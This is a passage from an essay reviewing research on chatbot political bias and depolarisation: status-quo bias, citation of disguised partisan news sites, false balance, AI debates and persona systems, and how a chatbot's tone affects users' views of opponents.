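Chatbots' advice can also depend on whether a policy is already in force. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović. In one scenario, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the rule. When the staffer instead asked whether to repeal the same rule, the chatbot advised keeping it.

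The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and described each policy both as new and as existing, collecting 28,800 responses from six chatbots. On average, the chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it was described as existing and about 34% of the time when it was described as new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in responses, so the tendency to favour existing policies seems to be common across chatbots and not a mistake by one company.

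Some caution about change is reasonable, because a repeal has costs and people may have planned around the existing rule. But a good answer would mention those costs so that readers could decide how much weight to give them. If the chatbot reaches a different conclusion without mentioning them, readers can't tell that the wording of their question affected the answer.

A chatbot with this tendency would help supporters of a carbon tax in a country that has one and opponents in a country that doesn't. A paired-prompt test could easily miss this, because it compares arguments for and against a policy without changing whether the policy exists. Designers could add a second pair of prompts, one about introducing the policy and one about repealing it.

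### Partisan sources without labels

OpenAI's test of bias left out web search, but many chatbots search the web before they answer. When they do, a model that treats both sides fairly can still fill its answer with one side's campaign material.

In September 2026, Politico published an audit of seven chatbots by analysts from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The analysts wrote questions based on recent stories from 12 "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as local newspapers. The sites were split evenly between left-leaning and right-leaning. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 81 of the 168 responses (48.2%) cited at least one of these sites, and only one of those 81 mentioned that the source was partisan.

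The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but with only 24 questions per chatbot, only the larger differences are informative. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, perhaps because the left-leaning sites published far more. The overall rate does not apply to ordinary political questions, because NewsGuard chose topics that these sites had covered.

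NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini (Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026).

A separate investigation by the American broadcaster NPR also found this kind of problem. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 responses about close congressional races, roughly half of those NPR tested. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided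 promoting them, so a company can apparently do something about the problem.

A link alone gives readers little protection, because a name like the Kalamazoo Beacon sounds like a local paper. The answer itself should say who publishes a source, or that the publisher is unknown. It should not rely on a site with 16 stories about one candidate to compare that candidate with others.

### When the evidence favours one side

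False balance means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one. The standard example is news coverage of climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 and found that about half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural explanations of global warming. Readers could easily have concluded that climate scientists were evenly divided.

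A designer can avoid this by splitting a question into parts. Whether a government should tax carbon depends partly on the settled fact that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. It also depends on open empirical questions, such as how much a particular tax would cost poorer households, and on values, because people disagree about how much the present generation should give up for later ones. A good answer would state the settled fact plainly, give a range of estimates for the cost, and present several positions on what people owe to later generations. Anthropic's rule allows for this, since Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking.

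Deciding which questions count as settled is difficult. People who distrust scientists may see that decision as taking sides, and a company that sells to everyone has a reason to treat too many questions as open. The answer can at least describe the evidence so that doubtful readers can check it.

The paired-prompt test can penalise accurate answers. Its graders look for similar strength of evidence on both sides, and some requests ask what research supports a position. If most of the research points one way, an accurate answer for the other side will be weaker, and the model may fail the pair. A score of 99% is therefore not necessarily better than one of 94%, because the higher-scoring model may have made the two sides look more equal than they are, especially if many of the topics have lopsided evidence.

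### Two debaters or one adviser?

Presenting both sides of a factual dispute may help readers work out who is right, because they can see each side challenge the other. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

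The 68 participants were split evenly between people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and sceptics. They judged whether a claim was true, then either read a debate or talked with a single adviser, and judged it again. In the debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and participants could question either one. The single adviser, also GPT-4o, argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time.

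Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. The benefit was clearest among people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with the debate than with the adviser. Sceptics, whom a designer would probably most want to reach, improved in both conditions. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with the debate, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

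The comparison also favours the debate, because few designers would deliberately build an adviser that is wrong half the time. The published figures make it possible to separate the sessions by whether the adviser was right:

| What participants read | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two models | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
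| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

An adviser that was right did much better than the debate. By these figures, a single adviser would lead to more accurate judgements than the debate if it were right more than about 70% of the time. The threshold is rough, because people might respond differently to an adviser whose record they knew. Still, it suggests that debate is mainly useful where the designer doubts the model's answer or the experts disagree. On a question that research has settled, a chatbot that gives the correct answer and its reasons will probably leave more people with accurate beliefs than a debate would.

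This experiment measured factual accuracy, so it does not show how either format affects hostility. It also does not show that a plain list of arguments for and against would work as well as a debate, because the debaters answered each other and participants could question them.

### How readers respond to balance

Balanced answers seem to earn trust. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the instructions made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Trust matters for depolarisation because people are unlikely to accept an account of the other side's views from a chatbot they think favours that side.

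Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, describes a study of people who are especially likely to distrust the mainstream media. Shreya Dubey of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues built a news chatbot called Infobot, which offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science and supported climate action, and four opposed climate action or described climate change as a hoax. Users chose headlines and read short summaries of the articles.

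In the first experiment, 84 Americans with strong beliefs in conspiracy theories trusted Infobot more than 93 with weak beliefs did, and were more eager to use such a chatbot again. But the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they believed that humans are warming the planet, so Dubey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 58 people selected for their views on climate change. Those who believed in a conspiracy again trusted Infobot more.

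The researchers suspect that conspiracy believers liked seeing their views treated as equal to mainstream science. That is plausible, but all participants used the same balanced chatbot, so the experiments can't show whether the balance caused their trust. These users might have trusted any chatbot more than a newspaper.

Trust did not lead to equal attention either. In the first experiment, people with strong conspiracy beliefs opened about as many mainstream articles as other participants, but spent significantly less time on them than on the alternative ones. Counting only clicks would have made their reading look more balanced than it was. The reported results concern how people used and rated the chatbot, and do not show that anyone changed their opinion of climate change or of the other side.

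Dubey warns that the feature which made Infobot appealing could also lend credibility to misinformation. A useful follow-up would compare Infobot with a version that offers the same eight articles but explains in each summary how well the evidence supports the claims. Conspiracy believers might trust that version less, but nobody yet knows by how much, or whether they would spend longer on the mainstream articles.

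## Debates between AI personas and the choice of who takes part

Rahman and colleagues' debaters argued over whether a factual claim was true, so two were enough. Political questions often have more than two answers, and people's answers often depend on their work and circumstances. Some designers therefore have a language model play several personas, such as a teacher, a student and an administrator who disagree about banning TikTok in schools. In the system described here, users choose which personas take part, and on average they pick more who agree with them than who don't.

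### How a persona debate works

Shi and colleagues built the system on GPT-4, one of the most capable language models at the time. Wong (2024), in *Exploring Multiple Perspectives to Mitigate Cognitive Biases through an Integrated Interface*, a master's thesis by a member of the team, explains many of the design decisions. A debate works like this:

1. The user types in a question, such as whether humans should colonise space, or picks one from a list.
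2. The model writes five personas. Each has a title (an aerospace engineer, say), a short background and an emoji, but no name and no stated opinion.
3. The user chooses which personas take part. Users can also edit personas, write their own or ask the model for another. When the model adds one, its instructions include the existing personas, which makes duplicates less likely.
4. The first persona argues for its position. The others then reply in turn, and the model's instructions for each reply include the transcript so far.
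5. Once every persona has spoken, the round is over. The user can change the cast and start another round.

The personas have titles instead of names because readers might take a named persona for a real person, and language models sometimes reproduce real names from their training data. The descriptions leave out opinions because Shi and colleagues worried that tying a background to an opinion would produce caricatures, for example if every shop owner opposed a higher minimum wage. Until a persona starts to argue, users have to guess its position from its title and background.

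Language models tend to write long answers, which Wong thought could put users off, so the instructions specify bullet points and at most 200 words. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so if the transcript gets too long, a separate program shortens it by picking out the most important sentences. This can hardly have mattered in the experiment, where participants ran an average of 1.9 rounds per topic. Five personas writing 200 words each add about 1,000 words per round, and GPT-4 could take in roughly 95,000 words, or more than 90 rounds.

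Users could also save an argument to a summary page by giving it a thumbs up or down, but they opened that page only about once in every eight rounds. They seem to have wanted to join the debate more than to save arguments from it. Some had thought the thumbs would influence the debate, and others wanted to add their own opinions or ask a persona for evidence.

### Testing a debate against two columns

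In *See Widely, Think Wisely*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already designed a system with several AI characters to help people out of filter bubbles. Their study did not compare the system with another interface, so we can't tell whether the characters helped or whether any display of opposing arguments would have done as well.

Shi and colleagues did make such a comparison, against a demanding baseline. This was a two-column search display from ArgumentSearch, an existing search engine that takes passages from web articles and links to the originals. Users of this display don't choose whose arguments appear.

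The experiment took place in a university usability lab with 40 people aged 18 to 34, most of them students. Each explored eight topics from the debate website ProCon.org, four with each system, and the researchers randomised which system came first. Before and after each topic, participants gave their position and their confidence in it. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency towards confirmation bias, and the researchers interviewed them. The session took up to two hours.

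The two systems differed in more than format, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of format. The search display led people to dense articles, many of them academic, while the personas wrote short bullet points without sources. A stricter test would show two groups the same arguments in the same words, presented in two columns for one group and as a debate between personas for the other.

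The experiment also did not measure hostility, so it cannot show whether a debate makes people like the other side any better, only whether it changes what they read and believe.

### Three formulas

The first measure is how much attention people paid to opposing text:

attention ratio = O / (O + A)

Here O is the time spent looking at opposing text divided by the length of that text, and A is the same for agreeing text. A score of 0.5 means the reader spent equal time per word on both sides. Without this adjustment for length, a side could score well by taking up more of the screen.

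Dividing reading time by word count makes sense for two columns, where the software decides how much text each side gets, but it can mislead when users decide. Suppose someone picks three personas who agree with them and one who doesn't. Each persona writes 100 words, and the user reads each for 20 seconds. The opposing side's score (O) is 20 / 100 = 0.2 seconds per word, and the agreeing side's (A) is 60 / 300 = 0.2. The ratio O / (O + A) is therefore 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, an even score, although the user spent only a quarter of the reading time on opposing text.

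The second measure is belief change. An early version of the study calculated it like this:

belief change = (position after − position before) × (confidence after + confidence before) / 2

Positions were on a five-step scale from very opposed to very supportive, and confidence ran from 1 to 5. The score multiplies the change in position by the average of the confidence ratings before and after. Someone who moves from somewhat supportive to neutral while their confidence falls from 4 to 2 scores −1 × 3 = −3. Someone who stays somewhat supportive while their confidence falls from 5 to 2 scores 0 × 3.5 = 0. The score is therefore zero for anyone who becomes less certain without changing position, although that is one of the main things a designer would hope to see in people with rigid beliefs.

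The only positions on the questionnaire in the final version are supportive, neutral and opposed, so a move from strong to mild support doesn't count as a change of position either.

The third measure concerns the cast:

persona selection = opposing personas chosen − agreeing personas chosen

The user with three agreeing personas and one opposing persona scores −2. A difference is easy to understand, but a cast of one opponent and two allies gets the same score as a cast of five opponents and six allies, which is much closer to balanced.

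### What people read and whom they picked

The debates did no better than the two-column search display. The attention ratio averaged 0.524 in the debates and 0.545 with the search display, and belief change averaged 0.40 and 0.47 respectively. Both differences slightly favoured the search display, but neither was statistically significant.

This does not establish that the two systems work equally well. When everyone uses both systems, a study needs about 8 / d² people to reliably detect an effect of size d, measured in standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores. A study of 40 people can therefore reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 or larger, and could easily have missed a modest advantage for either system.

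Both ratios are above 0.5, so people looked slightly longer at each word of opposing text than at each word of agreeing text. Eye tracking can't show whether they were considering the opposing arguments or looking for flaws in them. The students in the 1979 death penalty experiment were also critical of the study they disagreed with.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the attention ratio was lower in the debates because bullet points made opposing arguments easier to read. Participants complained about the search display's jargon and long documents, so this could be right. But the researchers had planned to treat more time on opposing text as a sign of less bias. If less time can instead mean easier reading, we can't use the ratio to judge which system is better.

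The choice of personas is the more worrying result. Persona selection averaged −0.91, so people picked about one fewer opposing persona than agreeing ones. The attention ratio doesn't reflect this. If a user picks two agreeing personas and one opposing one, all with equally long text, and has the average ratio of 0.524, only about 36% of their reading time goes to the opposing side. With two equally long columns, a ratio of 0.545 means that 54.5% of reading time goes to the opposing side.

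Shi and colleagues also excluded trials in which users had picked personas from only one side. They had little choice, because the attention ratio needs text from both sides. But a user who picks only personas they agree with is the clearest failure this design can have, and the average leaves those users out. The search display can't lose trials in this way, because it always shows both columns. If more of the excluded users had picked only agreeing personas than only opposing ones, which the selection score makes likely, then the average of 0.524 makes the debate look better than it is.

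In the interviews, participants described themselves as more even-handed than these figures suggest. Several said they had tried to balance the cast, and some with strong opinions said they had looked for opponents. They may have overstated their even-handedness, but they also chose from personas generated by GPT-4 without knowing those personas' views. If GPT-4 mostly produced characters who shared the students' views, even an unbiased student would have ended up with a cast that mostly agreed with them. One participant described having to "keep generating a persona until I find one with an opposing view". The score of −0.91 therefore reflects both what users wanted and what the model supplied, and the experiment can't separate the two.

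People who chose more opposing personas also changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38. This may be because people who are open to persuasion are more likely to choose opposing personas. One participant looked for them "in the hopes that it would maybe change my mind". Researchers would have to assign personas at random to find out whether the opposing personas themselves have an effect.

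Some people did change their minds for reasons they could explain. One reconsidered animal testing after reading that other technology can produce comparable data, which they had not thought of before. This resembles the experiment in which Fox News viewers watched CNN and changed their views on subjects where they learned something new. Trust seems to have mattered less. Participants generally found the search display more trustworthy, but one said it still wouldn't affect their opinion.

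### Why the early versions were more favourable

An early version of the same paper concluded that the debate reduced selective exposure and made people less attached to their original positions. The final version, from September 2025, withdrew both conclusions. Both versions used the same 40 participants, and Shi and colleagues describe the final one as a complete reanalysis with a revised method, so the change came from the analysis rather than from a new experiment.

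The early figures for belief change look impressive:

| Change in support for the proposal | Search display | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Less supportive | 11.8% | 24.4% |
| More supportive | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Unchanged | 68.2% | 62.5% |

The early version described "less supportive" as meaning less supportive of one's own initial position, but the scale was defined as support for the proposal, such as colonising space. Someone who moves from somewhat opposed to very opposed also becomes less supportive on this scale, even though their view has hardened. With a confidence of 3 before and after, they score −3, the same as the person who softened from mild support to neutral. The table may therefore show only that the personas argued better against the proposals than for them.

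The early analysis of attention had a different problem, which was that it did not compare the two systems directly. People looked longer at opposing text than at agreeing text with both the debates and the search display, but the difference was significant only for the debates. The researchers concluded that the debate worked better. However, two effects can be almost the same size even when only one is significant. Ratios calculated from the early averages are almost the same, at about 0.54 for the debate and 0.52 for the search display. In the final analysis, the search display has the higher ratio.

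People with a stronger general tendency towards confirmation bias looked less at opposing text, and this pattern seemed weaker in the debates. Shi and colleagues call this a buffering effect and present it as a finding in their abstract, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was .085, so a result at least this strong would turn up about one time in twelve if the debate made no difference. The study also tested whether the debate worked differently for people who knew the topic well. With two independent tests, at least one would produce a result this strong by chance about one time in six.

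The idea deserves a larger study, because a design that helps the most biased readers would be valuable even if it didn't help the average reader. For now, the evidence is too weak to justify choosing a debate instead of two columns.

### Stereotyped personas

Even if the descriptions leave out opinions, the model can still caricature people once the debate starts, because it has to generate the shop owner's views on the minimum wage from little more than an occupation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how fairly the personas represented different groups. They also cite research showing that models misrepresent groups' views on subjects such as climate change and misinformation.

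Users can't be relied on to notice when a persona is a stereotype. One participant liked a cosmetics representative's contradictory remarks about animal testing because "that's what they would actually say". The participant may have been right, but a persona can also seem realistic because it matches the reader's own stereotype. The debate then confirms a mistaken picture of the other side while appearing to broaden it. If the only gun owner in a debate opposes every restriction, the debate would also reinforce people's tendency to underestimate how varied the other side is.

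One remedy is to include two personas with the same background and different opinions, for example a rural sheriff who supports background checks and another who thinks they are useless. Readers would then see that the job doesn't determine the view. Another remedy is to base personas on surveys or interviews, so that the proportion of shop-owner personas for and against a policy reflects what real shop owners have told researchers. This takes more work, and it only helps on questions that researchers have already asked.

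### One model behind every persona

In this system, GPT-4 writes the teacher, the economist and the trade unionist, so they are not three separate sources of ideas. *When Debate Fails* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that copies of one model share the same patterns of reasoning, so a debate between them can amplify the model's biases instead of correcting them. In tests on strategy games, systematically varying each copy's instructions made the reasoning more diverse and the decisions more accurate.

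That is some support for personas, since a persona also varies the instructions. But a game has better and worse moves, so mistakes show up in the results. If all five personas overlook the same objection to a carbon tax, nothing in the debate reveals the gap. The reader may even think the subject has been discussed thoroughly, because the five personas have different jobs.

Using a different company's model for each persona might help. Wong designed the system so that another model could replace GPT-4, and tried it with Google's Gemini Pro during development. But Kim, Chang and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same argument, so it would be safer to have the personas present real people's arguments.

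### The advantage of speaking first

A debate with balanced participants can still favour one side if that side always speaks first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured this advantage in debates between language models. In each debate, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model took turns answering multiple-choice questions for four rounds. The majority's final answer counted as the group's answer. The researchers used ten pairings of models and about 800 questions, and changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last.

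The stronger model's influence is the share of questions on which the group chose its answer, counting only questions where the two sides would have answered differently on their own and the group ended up with one of those two answers. The group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

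Personality also affected influence. When the stronger model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 percentage points, while telling it to be more agreeable lowered it by 11.1. This suggests that giving each side the same number of personas does not guarantee a balanced debate. If the model tends to play nurses as accommodating and executives as stubborn, the executives' side may have more influence even with two speakers on each side.

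These results are about how models influence each other, not how they influence readers. Shi and colleagues' personas were also told to defend their positions, so they were probably less likely to give way than models looking for the right answer. An early speaker could still set the subject. If the first persona talks about the cost of a policy, the others will probably talk about cost too because they have to respond to the transcript, and an argument about fairness may never come up.

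The direction of the effect also depends on the set-up. Xu and colleagues cite another experiment in which models first wrote their answers independently and then read each other's, and the answers placed later had more influence.

A designer can easily deal with both effects. The personas could write their opening statements separately, before any of them has the transcript, and then reply to each other in an order that changes every round. Random order is better than a fixed rule, such as letting the opponent of a proposal open, because a fixed rule gives the same side the advantage every time. With only two rounds, about as many as participants ran, the designer could reverse the order in the second.

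### Free choice or a fixed cast?

If users choose too many personas that agree with them, the system could choose the personas instead. It could start every debate with two personas for the proposal and two against, and prevent users from changing them. The debate would then be as balanced as a two-column display, at least in the number of voices.

Letting people choose who takes part may make them think harder. In *Perspectra* (2025), 18 people developed research ideas with AI experts, and they showed more critical thinking when they chose the experts than when they used an ordinary group chat. But research ideas rarely involve people's political identities, so people have less reason to avoid an expert who will disagree than they would in a political debate. Shi and colleagues' participants also gave sensible reasons for wanting control. Some wanted to hear from the people a policy would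 affect most, such as workers and small business owners in a debate about universal basic income.

Choosing allies first isn't always a sign of bias, either. One participant who knew little about space colonisation started with two personas who supported it, to understand their case, and gradually added others. Someone who did this but ran out of time before adding the others would look biased in the data.

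News recommendation offers a closer parallel to politics. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) let readers adjust how much news they got on each topic and from each political side. Compared with a conventional interface, the controls helped people notice that they were in a filter bubble, and most ended up with less extreme news. Others used the controls to make their news more extreme, and many of those who moved to the centre ended up with less political variety than before.

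Something similar could happen with personas. A user who replaces a socialist and a libertarian with two moderate economists hears a calmer debate with fewer ideas. A designer who checks only for extremism would count this change as progress.

Requiring a minimum of opposing voices is a compromise between free choice and a fixed cast. The minimum has to be a share of the cast, because a user who must keep only one opponent can still add five allies, making the opponent one voice in six. Requiring at least 40% of the cast to oppose the user would prevent this. The rule could also let users replace an opponent they find tiresome with another from the same side.

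Even this rule has two weaknesses. First, the system must sort every persona into for or against, and some of the most useful personas don't fit either side. The sheriff who supports background checks in principle but has seen them fail locally would count as an ally to some users and an opponent to others. Second, the rule can't make users read what the opposing persona says. People spent similar time per word on each side in a lab with an eye tracker running, but at home they might scroll past the opponent.

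The starting cast probably matters more than any of these rules. Participants edited only about one persona in every five rounds, so most people kept roughly the cast the model gave them. A sensible first version would start with a balanced cast in random order, let users add and swap personas, and keep the share of opposing personas above a minimum. This design is a reasonable guess, since nobody has compared it with completely free choice.

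### Labels, stopping points and sources

Shi and colleagues suggest labelling each persona's position, or colouring its arguments by side, so that users notice when one side is overrepresented. Labels would have spared the participant who kept generating personas in search of an opponent. But they would also make opponents easier to avoid, and the experiment doesn't show whether users would more often use them to find opponents or to avoid them. A label for the whole group, such as "three for, one against", might be safer, because it would show the imbalance without identifying which personas to remove.

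Labels also conflict with the decision to leave opinions out of the personas' descriptions. The system can avoid this by having each persona write a one-sentence opening statement before the user chooses. The label would then describe something the persona has argued, and the user could judge whether the label was accurate.

Repetition is another problem. Participants said that later rounds mostly repeated earlier arguments, and one started choosing different personas to get new ideas. This may put off the people who know a subject best. Shi and colleagues report that participants familiar with a topic had less patience for arguments that offered nothing new. They propose that the system detect when a debate has stopped producing new arguments and tell the user, perhaps by having a persona say it has nothing to add.

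A debate between copies of one model can run out of new arguments long before it has covered the subject. If the system announces that the debate is finished, users may think they have heard everything worth hearing. It would be more accurate to say that these personas are repeating themselves, and the system could then offer a new persona or a link to something written by a person. It should also check each side separately for repetition, because one side may still be making new points when the other has stopped.

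The most serious fault is probably that the personas lack sources. Wong lists factual accuracy as a design goal and describes how personas could search the web for evidence before speaking, but left that feature for later work. The personas' claims therefore came from GPT-4 alone, which could invent statistics and state them as confidently as real ones. Participants asked for evidence, and one suggested a button that would check a highlighted claim against recent material on the web.

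Adding sources would bring back some of the search display's drawbacks. Participants found its documents hard to read, and one thought the excerpt seemed out of context. A persona could instead make its point in a sentence and link to the relevant passage. This would suit both readers who want to check the source and those who only want to follow the argument.

Shi and colleagues also consider showing how reliable each statement is, or admitting only arguments that meet a minimum standard of evidence. Under the second rule, the personas in a debate about whether the climate is warming would all accept that it is and bring different evidence for it, which avoids false balance. The researchers point out that the rule would sometimes be wrong, since a science teacher who wants to know why some people think the Earth is flat needs to hear their arguments. For that teacher, the system could include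 a flat-Earth persona and show the evidence against each claim directly below it.

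## Framing the opposing argument: tone, format and the user's task

The experiments with opposing posts and television channels could not separate the effect of who was speaking from the effect of how hostile the speaker was. Chatbots make this easier because researchers can have one model put the same case politely to some people and bluntly to others. They can also change what users have to do, such as defending their own view or arguing against it. The results so far suggest that arguments have the most effect on people's opinions, while tone has more effect on how they feel about those who disagree.

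### One objection in two tones

Conversational receptiveness means disagreeing in words that show one has listened, concede points and hedge claims. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) developed software that scores it from the words people use. When government executives held discussions with opponents, the opponents rated those with high scores as better teammates, but the executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this. People evidently misjudge how open they sound, so a company should test its chatbot's tone on readers who disagree with the chatbot, not on its own staff.

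*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, by Minson, Yeomans and colleagues, lists the weight that an updated version of the software gives each feature of the wording. Agreement ("you are right") and acknowledgement ("I understand that") have the largest weights, at about 0.26 each. Phrases such as "perhaps" and "I think" have weights of only 0.04 to 0.05. Negations such as "don't" lower the score (−0.07), as do "just" and "only" (−0.05). "Because" and "therefore" make almost no difference, so a chatbot can give reasons without sounding closed-minded.

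Suppose a user writes that background checks on all gun sales are common sense and that only extremists oppose them. These two invented replies make the same objection:

| Tone | Reply |
|---|---|
| Unreceptive | "That is wrong. Checks don't stop criminals, who simply get guns from friends or on the street. A wider law would only burden people who were never going to hurt anyone." |
| Receptive | "I understand that you want to keep guns away from dangerous people, and I agree that this matters. I think wider checks might do less than people hope, because someone planning a crime can sometimes get a gun from a friend or on the street. Perhaps much of the burden would fall on people who pose no danger." |

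The second reply is more polite, but it also makes a weaker claim. "Might do less than people hope" is easier to accept than "don't stop criminals", so any benefit could come partly from the more moderate content rather than the politeness. Hedging suits a disputed claim like this one, but it would make the evidence for a settled fact sound weaker than it is.

Receptive wording improves people's opinion of the writer. In one of Minson and colleagues' experiments, 729 people replied to a statement by a political opponent, about half of them after a short lesson in receptive wording. Another 2,328 people, who shared the opponent's politics, then rated the writers on qualities such as trustworthiness and likeability. Trained writers averaged 3.07 on a five-point scale, and the others averaged 2.52.

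Ratings of other people on the writer's political side rose much less, from 2.17 to 2.25. After adjusting for how much the ratings varied, Minson and colleagues estimated this effect at about a fifth of the effect on ratings of the writer. This is a serious limit for anyone trying to reduce polarisation, because people could come to like a polite chatbot without thinking much better of the people whose views it presents.

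### A chatbot that opposes people's strongest opinion

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested tone in two experiments, the first with 508 American Democrats and Republicans and the second with 527 people from a broader sample of the US population. Participants gave their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their position was most extreme, and exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot they knew was an AI.

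The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with one of four sets of instructions:

- The unreceptive bot argued against the participant's view, avoiding receptive phrases and using ones that signal a closed mind.
- The receptive bot also argued against the participant's view, but acknowledged their points and hedged its own. Only the first experiment included it.
- The listening bot did the same and added active listening, mainly by asking the participant questions.
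- The control bot had a pleasant chat about the participant's experience with firefighters.

The table gives effect sizes (d) for the main comparisons. Positive numbers mean polarisation fell more with the first bot. The two measures of feeling are a thermometer rating of a person who disagrees on the issue and ratings of that person's character, such as how selfish or open-minded they are.

| Comparison | Issue polarisation | Thermometer | Character ratings |
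|---|---|---|---|
| Listening bot against control | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Listening bot against unreceptive bot | No significant difference | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Receptive bot against control (first experiment) | No significant difference | −0.01 | 0.21, not significant |

The unreceptive bot reduced issue polarisation as much as the listening bot did, with an effect of 0.28 compared with the control, so being blunt did not make the arguments less persuasive. This finding depends on combining the two experiments, because issue polarisation did not differ significantly between the four groups in the first experiment.

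The change in opinions was also modest. By the published averages, the advantage over the control was about 0.3 points on a scale where the most extreme answer is 5 points from the middle. Averaged over everyone, positions moved towards the middle by 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second, so the control group, who had only discussed firefighters, must have moved too. This is probably because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, and such answers tend to be less extreme the second time. Without a control group, the chatbots' effect would have looked about twice as large.

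The bot's tone affected how people felt about their opponents. On the thermometer, the listening bot's advantage was much larger over the unreceptive bot (0.55) than over the firefighter chat (0.23), which implies that the unreceptive bot made people feel colder towards their opponents than an unrelated chat would have. The character ratings show no such harm. Even so, a chatbot that argues bluntly with users could be changing their opinions while making them like their opponents less.

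It is less clear whether receptive wording makes people warmer than they would otherwise have been. The receptive bot did not do significantly better than the control on either measure of feeling, while the listening bot did on both. However, Hruschka and Appel found no difference between the two bots in the first experiment, so they dropped the receptive bot from the second. These results do not establish that the listening bot's questions made the difference, and neither experiment tested questions without receptive wording.

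Users of the listening bot also described themselves as more open to information that might change their view (d = 0.26), which is the closest these experiments come to measuring belief rigidity. They were more willing than users of the unreceptive bot to talk with someone who disagreed with them (d = 0.29).

Participants' own wording also became more receptive during the conversation. Minson and colleagues had found something similar among 119 pairs of government executives, where the partner who began less receptive adapted more. But the change did not seem to last beyond the conversation. When Hruschka and Appel asked participants to reply to another person's opinion on a different topic, those who had used the listening bot were no more receptive than the others.

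Hruschka and Appel measured everything straight after the conversation, so their experiments cannot show whether any effects lasted. They also instructed the bots to argue against each person's view. Telling a chatbot to bring people to the midpoint is a different and more contentious goal.

### Arguing one's own side or the other side

A designer can change the user's task instead of the chatbot's tone. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans write arguments on issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. 469 argued with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone. Fourteen days later, 350 of them came back and did the same task on a new issue.

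The researchers randomly assigned users to argue either for or against their own view, with a chatbot that either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. They also randomly offered some users a £1 bonus for changing the chatbot's mind in a debate or revealing its blind spots in a discussion.

The chatbot always argued against the side the user took. Someone who supports postal voting and argues for it therefore hears the case against it. If they argue against postal voting, the chatbot defends it, and the only arguments against their own view are the ones they come up with themselves.

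People who argued their own side showed a larger fall in affective polarisation immediately after the conversation than people who argued against it (d = 0.21), and their opinions also moved further towards the other side (d = 0.20). Zhu and colleagues had expected arguing against one's own view to work better. They measured affective polarisation as the difference between people's ratings of those who agree with them on the issue and those who disagree.

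For people arguing their own side, it made no significant difference whether the conversation was a debate or a discussion. The results for the unreceptive bot were different, probably because people tolerate firm opposition better than dismissiveness. Zhu and colleagues' chatbot debated politely, beginning objections with phrases such as "No offense, but" and ending by commenting on the merits of the user's arguments, whereas Hruschka and Appel told the unreceptive bot to avoid anything conciliatory.

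Among people arguing against their own view, discussion reduced affective polarisation more than debate did (d = 0.26). It also had better results for empathy and support for democratic norms. Offering a bonus did not reduce polarisation, although people arguing the other side reported somewhat more empathy when offered one.

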